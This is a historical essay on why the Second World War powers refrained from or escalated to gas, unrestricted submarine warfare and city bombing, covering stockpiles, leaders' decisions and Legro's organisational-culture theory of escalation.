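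The chemist Frank Dinan told HistoryNet that Ambros had probably lied to Hitler. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. He also argued that Ambros, as a member of IG Farben's board, must have known that the tabun patent was secret. But Britain had published Schrader's patent for a related phosphorus compound in 1938, so Ambros could honestly have believed that foreign chemists were close to the same discovery.

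Publishing a compound did not necessarily reveal its use as a weapon. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds* gives the example of tetraethyl pyrophosphate, which attacks the same enzyme as tabun. Chemists first made it in 1854, but German scientists were the first to recognise how poisonous it was, around 1940.

The conference probably had less influence than HistoryNet suggests. Ambros testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, although some of the people around him did. He also told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the conference had discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production, which the government abandoned a few months later. Germany began building the sarin factory four months after the conference, so its leaders evidently still thought nerve agents worth having, if only to retaliate.

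### What the Allies missed

Allied intelligence often received reports of new German gases with astonishing properties, but analysts considered the reports unreliable. They worried more that Germany might use dichloroformoxime, a severe irritant that chemists already knew about. They also learned that Germany was making nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas. In 1943 the United States built a small nitrogen mustard plant, reportedly to mislead German intelligence.

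British and American chemists came close to finding nerve agents themselves. Bernard Saunders and his colleagues in Britain studied a family of poisonous phosphorus compounds that German chemists had first reported in 1932. One of them, DFP, can disable or kill by blocking the same enzyme as tabun does. But none of the Allied teams found tabun or sarin, even though Schrader's 1938 patent was publicly available in Britain.

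The Allies did not confirm that Germany had a new gas until April 1945, when they captured shells or bombs filled with tabun. Even then, many of their experts thought little of it. The Allies recognised the importance of nerve agents only when they discovered the German work on sarin, by which time the war in Europe was nearly over.

### Stocks and masks

Most belligerents entered the war with little gas and built up their stocks as it went on. The table gives figures from SIPRI in tons of chemical agent, excluding the weight of the bombs and shells. The early British figure includes an allowance for gases other than mustard.

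| Country | Early stock | Total by 1945 | Output of main agents | Masks and protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12,000 in 1939, 80% mustard gas | about 70,000 | Tabun 12,000; phosgene 5,000–10,500; nitrogen mustard 2,000 | 28 million civilian masks by the end of 1942; army masks leaked in extreme cold |
| Britain | about 2,000 early in the war, three-quarters mustard gas | about 35,000 | Mainly mustard gas and phosgene; no reliable breakdown | Enough masks for the whole population |
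| United States | about 500 in December 1941, half mustard gas | about 135,000 | Mustard gas 83,400; lewisite 20,000; phosgene 18,200; cyanogen chloride 11,400 | No need for civilian masks; masks and treated clothing for the Normandy landings |
| Soviet Union | no published figure | no published figure | Mustard gas, phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and others | Excellent army equipment, but uneven training |
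| Japan | no reliable figure | about 7,500 | Mustard gas and lewisite 5,000; diphenylcyanoarsine 1,957; hydrogen cyanide 255 | Very few civilian masks |

The American total is the most reliable because it closely matches production records for each agent. The early American figure is less certain, since other army papers list 642 short tons of mustard gas alone in June 1940. SIPRI estimated the British total from the weight of weapons that Britain dumped at sea after the war. For Germany, the US Strategic Bombing Survey gives 62,000 tons and a Soviet writer gives 250,000, several times the usual Western estimates.

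German intelligence believed that the Soviet Union could make at least 8,000 tons a month. At that rate it would have produced 288,000 tons in three years, more than twice the American total, so the estimate was probably too high. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* puts the combined stocks of the great powers at more than 400,000 tons. The four national totals in the table add to about 247,500 tons. If these figures are right, the Soviet Union and the smaller producers accounted for more than 150,000 tons, but nobody has published records that would confirm this.

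American planners preparing to invade Japan in 1945 wanted enough gas weapons to retaliate for sixty days, containing 10,000 to 15,000 tons of chemical agent. Japan had made less than this since 1930. Germany's tabun alone was roughly enough for a campaign of that size and probably a longer one, since tabun was more poisonous than the gases in the American plan. But about 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945.

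### Deterrence by an unknown weapon

The Geneva Protocol allowed all of these stockpiles, and the threat of retaliation served as the penalty for violations that its text lacked. But the stockpiles also alarmed rivals, who could not tell whether the weapons were meant for retaliation or a first strike.

The Allies had no nerve agents and so, as HistoryNet writes, could not have retaliated in kind if Germany had used tabun. They could still have replied with mustard gas and phosgene, and by the later years of the war they had the bombers to drop them on German cities. Germany's monopoly on nerve agents would have made its own attacks deadlier without protecting its people from the response.

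Tabun also did not add to Germany's power to deter, because the Allies did not know it existed. Their caution about German gas came mostly from fear of mustard gas and other agents they already knew. Germany could have revealed that it had something worse, but that would have sacrificed surprise and shown Allied chemists what to look for. Keeping tabun secret preserved an advantage that could help Germany only if it attacked.

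German experts also underestimated that advantage because they thought the Allies had nerve agents or could soon copy them. In this case the error favoured restraint. If they had correctly judged that only Germany had nerve agents, and had also wrongly believed that Allied stocks of older gases were small, the same secrecy could have made a surprise attack more tempting.

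## Why gas was not used between the major powers, 1939–1945

None of the major powers began a gas war against another between 1939 and 1945, although all of them had gas and most expected the enemy to use it. Their leaders considered using it several times, usually when they faced invasion, defeat or a landing likely to bring heavy casualties.

### Pledges and threats

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Hitler told the German parliament that Germany would use poison gas against anyone who used it first. Two days later, Britain and France declared that they would observe the Geneva Protocol, and Germany gave a similar assurance that month. SIPRI suggests Hitler was thinking of his fast-moving columns, which gas could have slowed.

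Governments were unsure whether threats would prevent a gas war or start one. In 1940 and 1941, Winston Churchill avoided publicly promising retaliation because the Germans might conclude that Britain meant to strike first. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to declare that it would observe the Geneva Protocol, which it had not ratified. Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that only fear of retaliation would deter the Axis and that a declaration would look weak. His advice was to "keep our mouths tight shut", as quoted in Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985).

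Churchill abandoned his caution in May 1942, after the Soviet government told him that Germany might use gas on the eastern front. He announced that Britain would treat such an attack "exactly as if it were used against ourselves" and would use gas against military targets across Germany. German officials replied that he was covering up plans for a British first strike.

In April 1943 Churchill heard a rumour from Spain about new German gas plans. In a telegram to Stalin, he offered to renew Britain's warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943), and Britain repeated it that month. *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, by the State Department official Dunn (1943), records that President Franklin Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding a warning of his own. But in June Roosevelt issued his own threat and promised not to use gas first.

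These promises also restrained the governments that made them. Anyone in London or Washington who wanted to use gas first now had to persuade a leader to break his public promise. A 1934 order had let American forces use chemical weapons from the start of a war. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, cancelled it in April 1942, and from that December only the president could authorise the use of gas.

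### Britain and the Soviet Union on the defensive

Germany had little use for gas in its first campaigns because its armies relied on speed, and mustard gas would have contaminated the ground they meant to cross. The New Republic's wartime article *Poison Gas in War* gave this explanation and added that England was the only place where Germany might have found gas useful. Poland and France had more to gain from slowing an invader, but they probably had too little gas ready and would have poisoned their own civilians.

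In June 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, it seriously considered being the first to use gas. General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using it against the invaders. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quotes his subordinates' objections. The Director of Home Defence thought Britain would gain a minor surprise, lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and then suffer retaliation in its crowded cities. Major General Henderson, on Dill's own staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. On 30 June Churchill sided with Dill.

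If Germany had invaded Britain in 1940, gas would have been effective against troops crowded onto the beaches. Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas, but SIPRI considers this enough to attack the first wave, using spray tanks on light bombers. Germany had four times as many bombers with which to retaliate, but most British civilians had masks, and a gas attack on them might have brought the United States into the war. SIPRI therefore doubts that fear of retaliation would have stopped Churchill from using gas.

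The invasion never came, so he did not have to decide. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his instruction from September: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". This contradicts his position in June, unless he meant it to apply only to gas attacks on German cities.

The Soviet Union had good military reasons to use gas after Germany invaded in June 1941. Contaminated ground could have delayed the German columns, whose supply lines were long and vulnerable. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that the Germans had thought Soviet gas attacks possible in the autumn of 1941 and the summer of 1942.

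The most direct evidence of why the Soviets held back comes from Colonel V. V. Pozdnyakov, chief chemical officer of a Soviet army corps until the Germans captured him in 1942. He wrote that the retreating army had lost its forward gas stores and some of its protective equipment, that gas was complicated to transport and, above all, that German retaliation would have caused even greater disorder among Soviet troops. Commanders reportedly denied their chemical units even smoke, in case the Germans claimed it was gas. Pozdnyakov was too junior to know what Stalin thought, but he describes an army in no condition to fight a gas war.

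### Normandy

The Allied landings in France gave Germany its best opportunity to use gas. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops in the assault, later wrote that they would have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if Germany had used even a little persistent gas there. In 1946 the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service estimated that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Ochsner also thought gas would have worked.

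Germany held back mainly because the Allies could attack its cities with gas. They controlled the air, and millions of German civilians had no masks. If Germany used gas, the Allies planned to respond with two operations within 48 hours, each with 400 bombers carrying only gas. The German army was also vulnerable because it relied increasingly on horses to move supplies and had too little rubber to make masks for them. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, reportedly said after his capture that this had been a strong reason not to use gas.

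The Allies also had reasons not to start a gas war. A British planner who worked on a 1943 study recalled its conclusion that gas would add nothing decisive to the bombing of Germany, but that German gas could be decisive on the Normandy beaches. Shortly before the landing, the British chiefs of staff worried about the decision by General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander, to use white phosphorus, a smoke and incendiary chemical that burns flesh. They feared that using it mainly against people might break the Protocol and give Germany an excuse to retaliate with gas. Eisenhower refused to change his plans, and Germany did not respond with gas.

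### Churchill's request of July 1944

Before D-Day, Churchill proposed cutting the workforce that made gas. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the landing, and he asked to reconsider the matter on 6 July, thirty days after D-Day. By then German V-1 flying bombs were hitting London, and that day he asked his military advisers to study a gas attack on Germany.

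Churchill wanted to be able to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" and many others with gas, so that most of their inhabitants would need constant medical attention. He would do this only if it were a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He called it absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the previous war, and compared changing attitudes to gas with the changing length of women's skirts. He believed that Germany had refrained from using gas against Britain only because it feared retaliation.

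The planners' report of 26 July rejected the idea on purely military grounds, according to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). The planners argued that a gas campaign would take bombers away from more useful targets without being decisive. They expected that Germany would probably retaliate against England and might use gas elsewhere in Europe or on Allied prisoners of war. They thought anthrax bombs might have a major effect on the war, but Britain depended on American supplies, which would be inadequate until well into 1945. Lewis' *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* points out that Churchill had not asked about anthrax.

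On 29 July Churchill wrote that he was not at all convinced, but he gave way. He complained privately that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The planners may also have had moral or legal objections that they did not raise, since he had made it clear that he did not want to hear them.

### Germany's last months

By the autumn of 1944 Germany's leaders had less to lose. Albert Speer testified that senior Nazis Joseph Goebbels, Robert Ley and Martin Bormann were pressing to use gas. According to Speer's memoirs, Hitler suggested at a military conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance and that Britain and the United States would accept its use in the east. When nobody agreed, he dropped the subject. Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British after Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945.

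While on trial, Speer claimed that he had kept raw materials from the gas factories and urged Hitler not to use gas, but he had reason to exaggerate his opposition. There is inconclusive evidence that Hitler authorised gas in the last months of the war, though some writers maintain that he refused it to the end.

In the repeated game, a leader who does not expect to survive defeat has no reason to hold back. But Hitler could not use gas without his officers, and most of them opposed it. They probably hoped to outlive the war, and their families lived within reach of Allied bombers. Germany also kept its gas stocks inside its borders so that desperate commanders at the front could not use them without permission.

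Some writers attribute Hitler's restraint to his experience of British mustard gas in October 1918. If so, his aversion applied only to the battlefield, because his government was murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers. On 16 September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a group campaigning in the United States, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless these killings stopped. Moon recounts in *Pressing at the Limits* that the committee cited Roosevelt's threats of retaliation. The Joint Chiefs decided the matter was outside their responsibility.

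### The Pacific islands and the invasion of Japan

During the fighting for the Mariana Islands in 1944, the Japanese army's general staff asked permission to use gas, but Prime Minister Tojo refused. That summer Japan withdrew gas stocks from its forward units so that no local commander could provoke American retaliation.

American demands to use gas grew as casualties rose. In November 1943 American forces had more than 3,400 men killed or wounded in four days at Tarawa, a small Pacific atoll. Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas, which he said could shorten the war with little risk of Japanese reprisals. Two newspapers published an editorial headed "We Should Have Used Gas At Tarawa", which shocked many readers, according to TIME's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?*. Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division,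 rejected Porter's request because using gas against Japan would give Germany an excuse to use it against the landings in France.

By one account, the Joint Chiefs approved a plan to shell Iwo Jima with gas before the February 1945 landing, and Roosevelt vetoed it. Historians have strongly questioned this story. Marshall did want to use gas on Okinawa that spring. He thought it would keep the Japanese in their masks for about a week and leave them too weak to resist the landing. He later said that British fear of German retaliation was the main reason the United States did not use gas.

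Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that obstacle, and Roosevelt's death in April had removed another. General Joseph Stilwell recommended gas for the invasion of Japan, and General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to use it at once. On 29 May Marshall proposed to Stimson using gas against the last Japanese pockets of resistance, arguing that it was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers.

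American public support for using gas also seemed to be growing. In a September 1944 poll, 23 per cent favoured using it against Japanese cities. In June 1945, 40 per cent favoured using it if that would reduce American casualties. Only the second question referred to casualties, so the polls do not show how much opinion had changed.

American forces in the Pacific had far too little gas for a large campaign. In July planners calculated that they would need 1,139,000 chemical bombs in the first month but had only 248,000 in the region, or 22 per cent. Making more would have taken bomb casings away from the incendiary programme, which had already burned much of Tokyo. Even so, the Joint Chiefs agreed that they could probably be ready to attack in November.

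SIPRI writes that American intelligence also overestimated the Japanese threat and expected Japan to use gas against the landing force and civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. According to American Heritage, however, army planners knew Japan had made very little gas. The planners expected only limited retaliation against civilians, so they do not seem to have thought the risk prohibitive.

On 20 June Admiral William Leahy, President Harry Truman's chief of staff, reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first. The Joint Chiefs never seriously debated the proposal, and nobody asked Truman to decide. The first successful test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July, gave him another way to try to end the war. Bernstein thinks Truman might eventually have agreed to gas if the fighting had continued into the winter.

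### Incidents that did not escalate

Several accidents and false reports could have started a gas war. In September 1939 mustard gas injured fourteen German soldiers as they cleared a bridge at Jaslo in Poland. Ochsner flew there and confirmed that it was mustard gas, but concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. The Poles had apparently used a gas meant for training. German propagandists accused Britain of supplying it, but the German army did not retaliate.

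There is, however, some evidence that Germany used gas on the eastern front. In May 1942 German military authorities reportedly admitted that their forces had twice used gas by mistake, once in Poland and once in Crimea. A Soviet account also accuses the Germans of pumping gas that month into the quarries of Adzhimushkai in Crimea, where soldiers and civilians were sheltering, and says that searchers later found more than 3,000 bodies. Ochsner maintained that German orders prohibited such attacks. Britain did not carry out Churchill's threat to retaliate, and the United States never carried out Roosevelt's on behalf of China.

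In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, many of whom suffocated in the fires. Their bodies turned such bright colours that the Germans suspected gas and began preparing to retaliate, until post-mortem examinations ruled out gas.

In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari damaged an Allied ship carrying mustard gas, and the gas escaped. The Allies went to great lengths to conceal this, the historian Richard Overy notes in *Holding Their Breath*, a EuropeNow review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey. They had brought the gas for retaliation, but Germany might have thought they were preparing a first strike. At Anzio, where Allied troops landed in January 1944, a German shell reportedly hit an Allied gas dump and sent a cloud towards the German lines. The Allied commander is said to have warned his opponent and assured him it was an accident.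 This account comes from SIPRI, which dates the incident to early 1943, a year before the landing.

Japanese soldiers threw hydrogen cyanide grenades at Americans on Guadalcanal in January 1943. The United States treated such attacks as the acts of desperate local commanders.

Jaslo and Kassel did not lead to a gas war because the Germans investigated before deciding whether to retaliate. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that armed forces more readily accept that an incident was an accident when it involves a weapon they dislike. This fits Ochsner's conclusion at Jaslo, but Germany also used the incident for propaganda, which Legro would not expect of such a force.

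### Which explanations fit the cases

Fear of retaliation best explains why Germany did not use gas in Normandy, and it also influenced Britain in July 1944. Britain's fear for its own cities helped to restrain the United States in the Pacific until Germany surrendered. After that, the United States still did not use gas, although Japan had little ability to retaliate. Overy also points out that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could expect the other to bomb back. Fear of retaliation was therefore more effective against gas than against bombing, which suggests that governments had other reasons to avoid gas.

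Poor preparation mattered most at the beginning of the war, but Schmidt (2017) argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that it would not have stopped the Allies from using gas if their military situation had required it. Churchill's support for Dill in 1940, when Britain had little mustard gas, is evidence for this view. Unreadiness was also partly a choice. The United States made more gas than any other Western power, but its Pacific commanders gave it a low priority and did not want to use shipping space for it. This largely caused the shortage of 1945, which was a real obstacle.

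The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* that strong modern armies avoid gas because it does not suit the way they fight. They rely on concealment and rapid movement, and lingering gas hinders their own troops. A mask and suit that protect against gas cost a few hundred dollars, but nothing a soldier can carry will protect him from a one-ton bomb. Devereaux doubts that any of the powers would have held back if it had thought gas could win the war, least of all Stalin with German troops near Moscow.

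Devereaux's argument fits the German campaigns of 1939–1941 well, but it fits landings and cave defences less well, because the target could not easily move away. Bradley and Marshall both thought gas would be powerful in such cases. Masks did not make gas useless either, since Marshall's plan for Okinawa depended on forcing the Japanese to wear them. Devereaux may be right that gas was unlikely to win the war, but commanders believed it could win particular battles.

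Leaders' attitudes explain some decisions but not the overall pattern. Roosevelt opposed gas and Churchill was willing to use it, yet neither the United States nor Britain did. Using gas generally required the support of both political leaders and senior officers, who seldom agreed. In July 1944 Churchill wanted a gas attack, but his military advisers did not. In Germany Goebbels favoured gas while most generals opposed it, and in Japan Tojo overruled his own general staff. The clearest exception is Britain in June 1940, when Churchill and the head of the army agreed to use gas if Germany invaded.

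SIPRI judged that law had little direct influence on these decisions. The United States and Japan, for example, refrained from a gas war though neither was bound by the Protocol. SIPRI thinks law mattered earlier, because it helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon. Armies that regarded gas as illegitimate trained little with it and bought less of it, and their leaders were less willing to authorise it. The historian Frederic Brown concluded that the American army's failure to adopt gas as a normal weapon restrained the United States more than fear of retaliation did.

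The political scientist Richard Price gives moral and legal norms a larger role in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that the Hague ban had marked gas as illegitimate before armies adopted it, so leaders had to justify gas in a way they did not have to justify other destructive weapons. This could explain why fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas but not bombing. It also fits the American debate of 1945. Marshall felt he had to argue that gas was no worse than flamethrowers, and Stilwell suggested using it only on military targets to avoid the "stigma" of gassing civilians. But both men were prepared to use it, and Churchill thought the taboo was just a fashion.

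## Submarine and bombing rules, 1939–1942

Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in the Second World War, but both abandoned the limits on submarines and bombing that they had accepted beforehand. Within about six weeks of the war's start, Germany returned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning or provision for the people aboard. City bombing took about a year to escalate. Accidents contributed to both escalations. Legro developed his theory of organisational culture partly to explain why some accidents ended restraint and others did not.

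### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare around Britain in February 1915. In May a German submarine, or U-boat, sank the British liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines for a time, but it resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917, and the United States declared war two months later.

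After the First World War, the naval powers tried to make submarines follow the rules for surface warships. The Washington submarine treaty of 1922 required a submarine that could not obey these rules to leave merchant ships alone, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Like the treaty's gas ban, this rule never came into force, but the naval powers revived the idea in Article 22 of the London treaty of 1930. Under that article, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. *Submarine and Place of Safety* gives the full text, under which lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land or another ship made them safe in the existing sea and weather.

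Article 22 had no time limit, so it remained in force when the rest of the 1930 treaty expired. The naval powers repeated the article word for word in the London Protocol of 6 November 1936, which other states could join, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* records that Germany joined on 23 November and the Soviet Union the following February. By early 1939 more than forty states had accepted the rule. Japan was among the first, though it was about to leave the naval treaties.

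A lone submarine could hardly ever follow the rule far from land. A 1932 article for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that submarines had no safe place for passengers and were often too slow and lightly armed to stop a merchant ship from escaping. Their main weapon, the torpedo, worked best without warning. The Protocol therefore came close to banning submarine attacks on trade in the open ocean, though not explicitly. It also left unclear whether a merchant ship lost its protection by carrying guns or sailing under naval escort.

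### The *Athenia* and the German campaign

Hitler had reason to obey the Protocol because he hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States, and U-boats had damaged relations with both in the First World War. When Germany invaded Poland, 18 of its 26 ocean-going U-boats were already in position around the British Isles. Their captains had orders to follow the rules, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war.

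That evening Captain Lemp of U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* about 250 miles north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people. He said he had taken it for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both claims, and adds that the evening was clear and the U-boat came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Hitler and Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, did not believe that a U-boat was responsible, and only Dönitz thought one might be. Hitler forbade further attacks on passenger ships, while Germany publicly denied sinking the *Athenia*.

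The British government treated the sinking as deliberate. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, organised convoys with warship escorts and told crews to report submarines by radio, as it had planned before the war. In October it announced that merchant ships should ram U-boats if they could. These measures protected the crews but made the Protocol harder for U-boats to follow, because a U-boat that surfaced to give a warning risked gunfire, and a radio report could bring a destroyer or an aircraft. German officers cited the British measures when they asked for permission to attack without restrictions.

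A German naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 proposed getting around the rules by giving "silent approval" for sinking darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used. Captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the victim for a warship, which was Lemp's explanation for sinking the *Athenia*. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. By mid-October, however, U-boats could attack most British merchant ships without warning. In August 1940 Germany declared a blockade zone around Britain in which it would sink neutral ships too. Britain kept to the rules for longer, but by the spring of 1940 its own submarines were attacking German merchant ships without restriction.

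### The American order and the trial of Dönitz

The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because of unrestricted submarine warfare, and it signed the London Protocol in 1936. It abandoned the protocol's rule within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners and their supporters, Admiral Thomas Hart of the Asiatic Fleet ordered unrestricted warfare two hours after the first strike, without consulting anyone. About two and a half hours later, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the whole navy a similar order: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare."

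The navy had been considering this policy for months. In March 1941 the Naval War College recommended it for a war with Japan. The General Board, a panel of senior officers, rejected the recommendation, but Stark kept the memorandum. Historians have found no document showing that President Roosevelt took part in the decision. Stark acted before Washington could have known much about how Japanese submarines were treating merchant ships, so the order was hardly a response to Japanese violations of the Protocol.

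The American policy later helped Dönitz, who had become head of the German navy in 1943. When the Allies tried him at Nuremberg, his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Kranzbühler offered them in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz confirmed that American submarines had waged unrestricted warfare from the first day. The prosecutors also accused Dönitz of forbidding his crews to rescue survivors. In trial records published by Harvard Law School, the defence responded by citing a British order forbidding ocean-going merchant ships to help a ship attacked by a U-boat. The comparison was weak because the British order kept other ships away from a submarine, whereas Dönitz's captains had sunk the ships themselves.

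The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, since the Admiralty had made them part of its warning and defence system. It did find that he had violated the Protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. The judges reasoned that a captain who could not rescue the people aboard a merchant ship had to let it go. However, they did not base his ten-year sentence on these violations, because the Allies had broken the Protocol too. They cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

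### Bombing without a treaty

States had no treaty on bombing comparable to the London Protocol. The Hague regulations of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns, but an attacker could argue that any city containing troops or guns was defended. Britain considered giving up its naval blockade, its best weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air warfare.

On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt appealed to the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, each on condition that its enemies did the same. Their replies did not settle what counted as a military target. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and historians disagree about whether these were defended cities.

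Restraint between Britain and Germany lasted until May 1940. On the night of 11–12 May, British aircraft bombed the German city of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. They returned on 14–15 May and also hit Aachen. The historian H. W. Koch suspects that Bomber Command acted on its own authority, but ministers showed little irritation when they heard about the second raid. On 15 May the government formally approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

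Germany did not retaliate, although Hitler's security service was reporting the raids. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked during the battle for France, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted alone. Even after France fell, he ordered the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to defeat the RAF and support an invasion. He allowed it to bomb cities to terrorise civilians only in retaliation.

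Britain responded very differently to a German mistake. On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot an aircraft factory and oil installations about twenty miles east of London and bombed the city, causing light damage and killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London and sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. On 25 August Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin, and the RAF sent about 100 bombers. Legro notes that the small scale of the German raid gave Britain good reason to suspect an accident. By one uncorroborated account, Britain also knew of Hitler's ban from intercepted messages. Churchill had been asking about bombing Berlin since July and had given 1 September as a planning date.

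The Luftwaffe began its mass attacks on London on 7 September 1940. In February 1942 the British government told Bomber Command to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

### Legro's theory and its rivals

Legro asks why Britain answered a raid that killed four people when Germany had ignored several raids on its own cities. He attributes the difference to organisational culture, the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. A service promotes officers who share these beliefs and funds the methods they favour. Those methods then look more practical than the alternatives, partly because they have received more money. In wartime, political leaders depend on the service for expert advice and have little time to change its plans, so its culture limits the choices they see.

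This culture also affects how a service interprets an accidental violation by the enemy. Officers tend to see the violation as deliberate and stress the advantages of retaliating if the forbidden weapon suits their service's way of fighting, while those who dislike the weapon tend to accept that it was an accident, keep reports of it quiet and reassure the enemy.

The RAF had taught since the First World War that bombing an enemy's industry and morale could win a war. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. Germany organised the Luftwaffe mainly to support armies. German submariners trained to attack merchant shipping, while the Royal Navy regarded submarines as weapons for weaker powers and used them mostly to attack warships and gather intelligence.

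Legro supports the contrast at sea with two British incidents. On 10 September 1939 the submarine *Triton* mistakenly sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In his view this was the kind of error to expect from crews trained to hunt warships. On 12 December the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the Protocol required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so he could lawfully have torpedoed it.

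He compares his theory with three others. The first is based on "friction", the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz's word for the chance, confusion and fatigue that upset plans in war. It predicts that unintended escalation is most likely in complex and intense fighting. The second is based on the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other feel less safe. It predicts that escalation is likely when striking first brings a large advantage or when a side must use a weapon quickly or lose it. The third, standard organisation theory, assumes that all armed services want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so it predicts that they will escalate wherever they have routines for using a weapon.

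The table shows whether each theory predicts an accident or escalation in each case, and whether one happened. A question mark means Legro finds no clear prediction.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Organisational culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines: Britain, *Oxley* | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submarines: Britain, *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
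| Submarines: Germany, *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing: Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing: Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The culture explanation correctly predicts all seven cases, and standard organisation theory correctly predicts three. Friction and the security dilemma each make predictions for six cases and are right in two.

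### How strong is the evidence?

These scores make the theory look stronger than it is. All seven cases come from two countries in one war, and the *Oxley* case does not involve a restraint agreement. The *Athenia* case depends on a single captain, Lemp. Other U-boat captains had the same training, and in the following weeks several stopped merchant ships and let the crews board lifeboats before sinking the ships. Culture may have made a sinking like the *Athenia* more likely, but it does not explain why Lemp fired when others followed their orders.

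The theory also risks circular reasoning. Legro infers a service's culture from its doctrine, plans and exercises, as well as from letters and memoirs. If plans to use a weapon are evidence of a culture, it is unsurprising that the culture predicts the weapon's use. Experts can also read the same plans differently. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe did emphasise strategic bombing. Legro replies that its planning documents consistently ranked it below destroying enemy air power and supporting the army and navy.

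His best answer to the charge of circularity is that culture sometimes conflicted with strategic need. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight there, yet the navy never seriously considered a cheaper submarine blockade.

The table also omits fear of retaliation, which mattered for gas. Legro leaves out strategic calculations like this because he wants to explain escalation that governments did not intend. But both fear of retaliation and culture predict restraint in the two gas cases, so we cannot use those cases to decide which explanation is better. The security dilemma may also deserve a better score. Lemp lost little by waiting, but once Britain had armed its merchant ships, a U-boat captain who surfaced to warn one risked his crew.

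Churchill's decision to bomb Berlin has good strategic explanations. The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill wanted to draw the Luftwaffe from the RAF's fighter bases to London. Legro answers that little direct evidence supports this, and that the fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later. A simpler explanation is that Britain had few other ways to attack Germany after the fall of France. Churchill wrote in July that he saw no way to win without a devastating bomber offensive.

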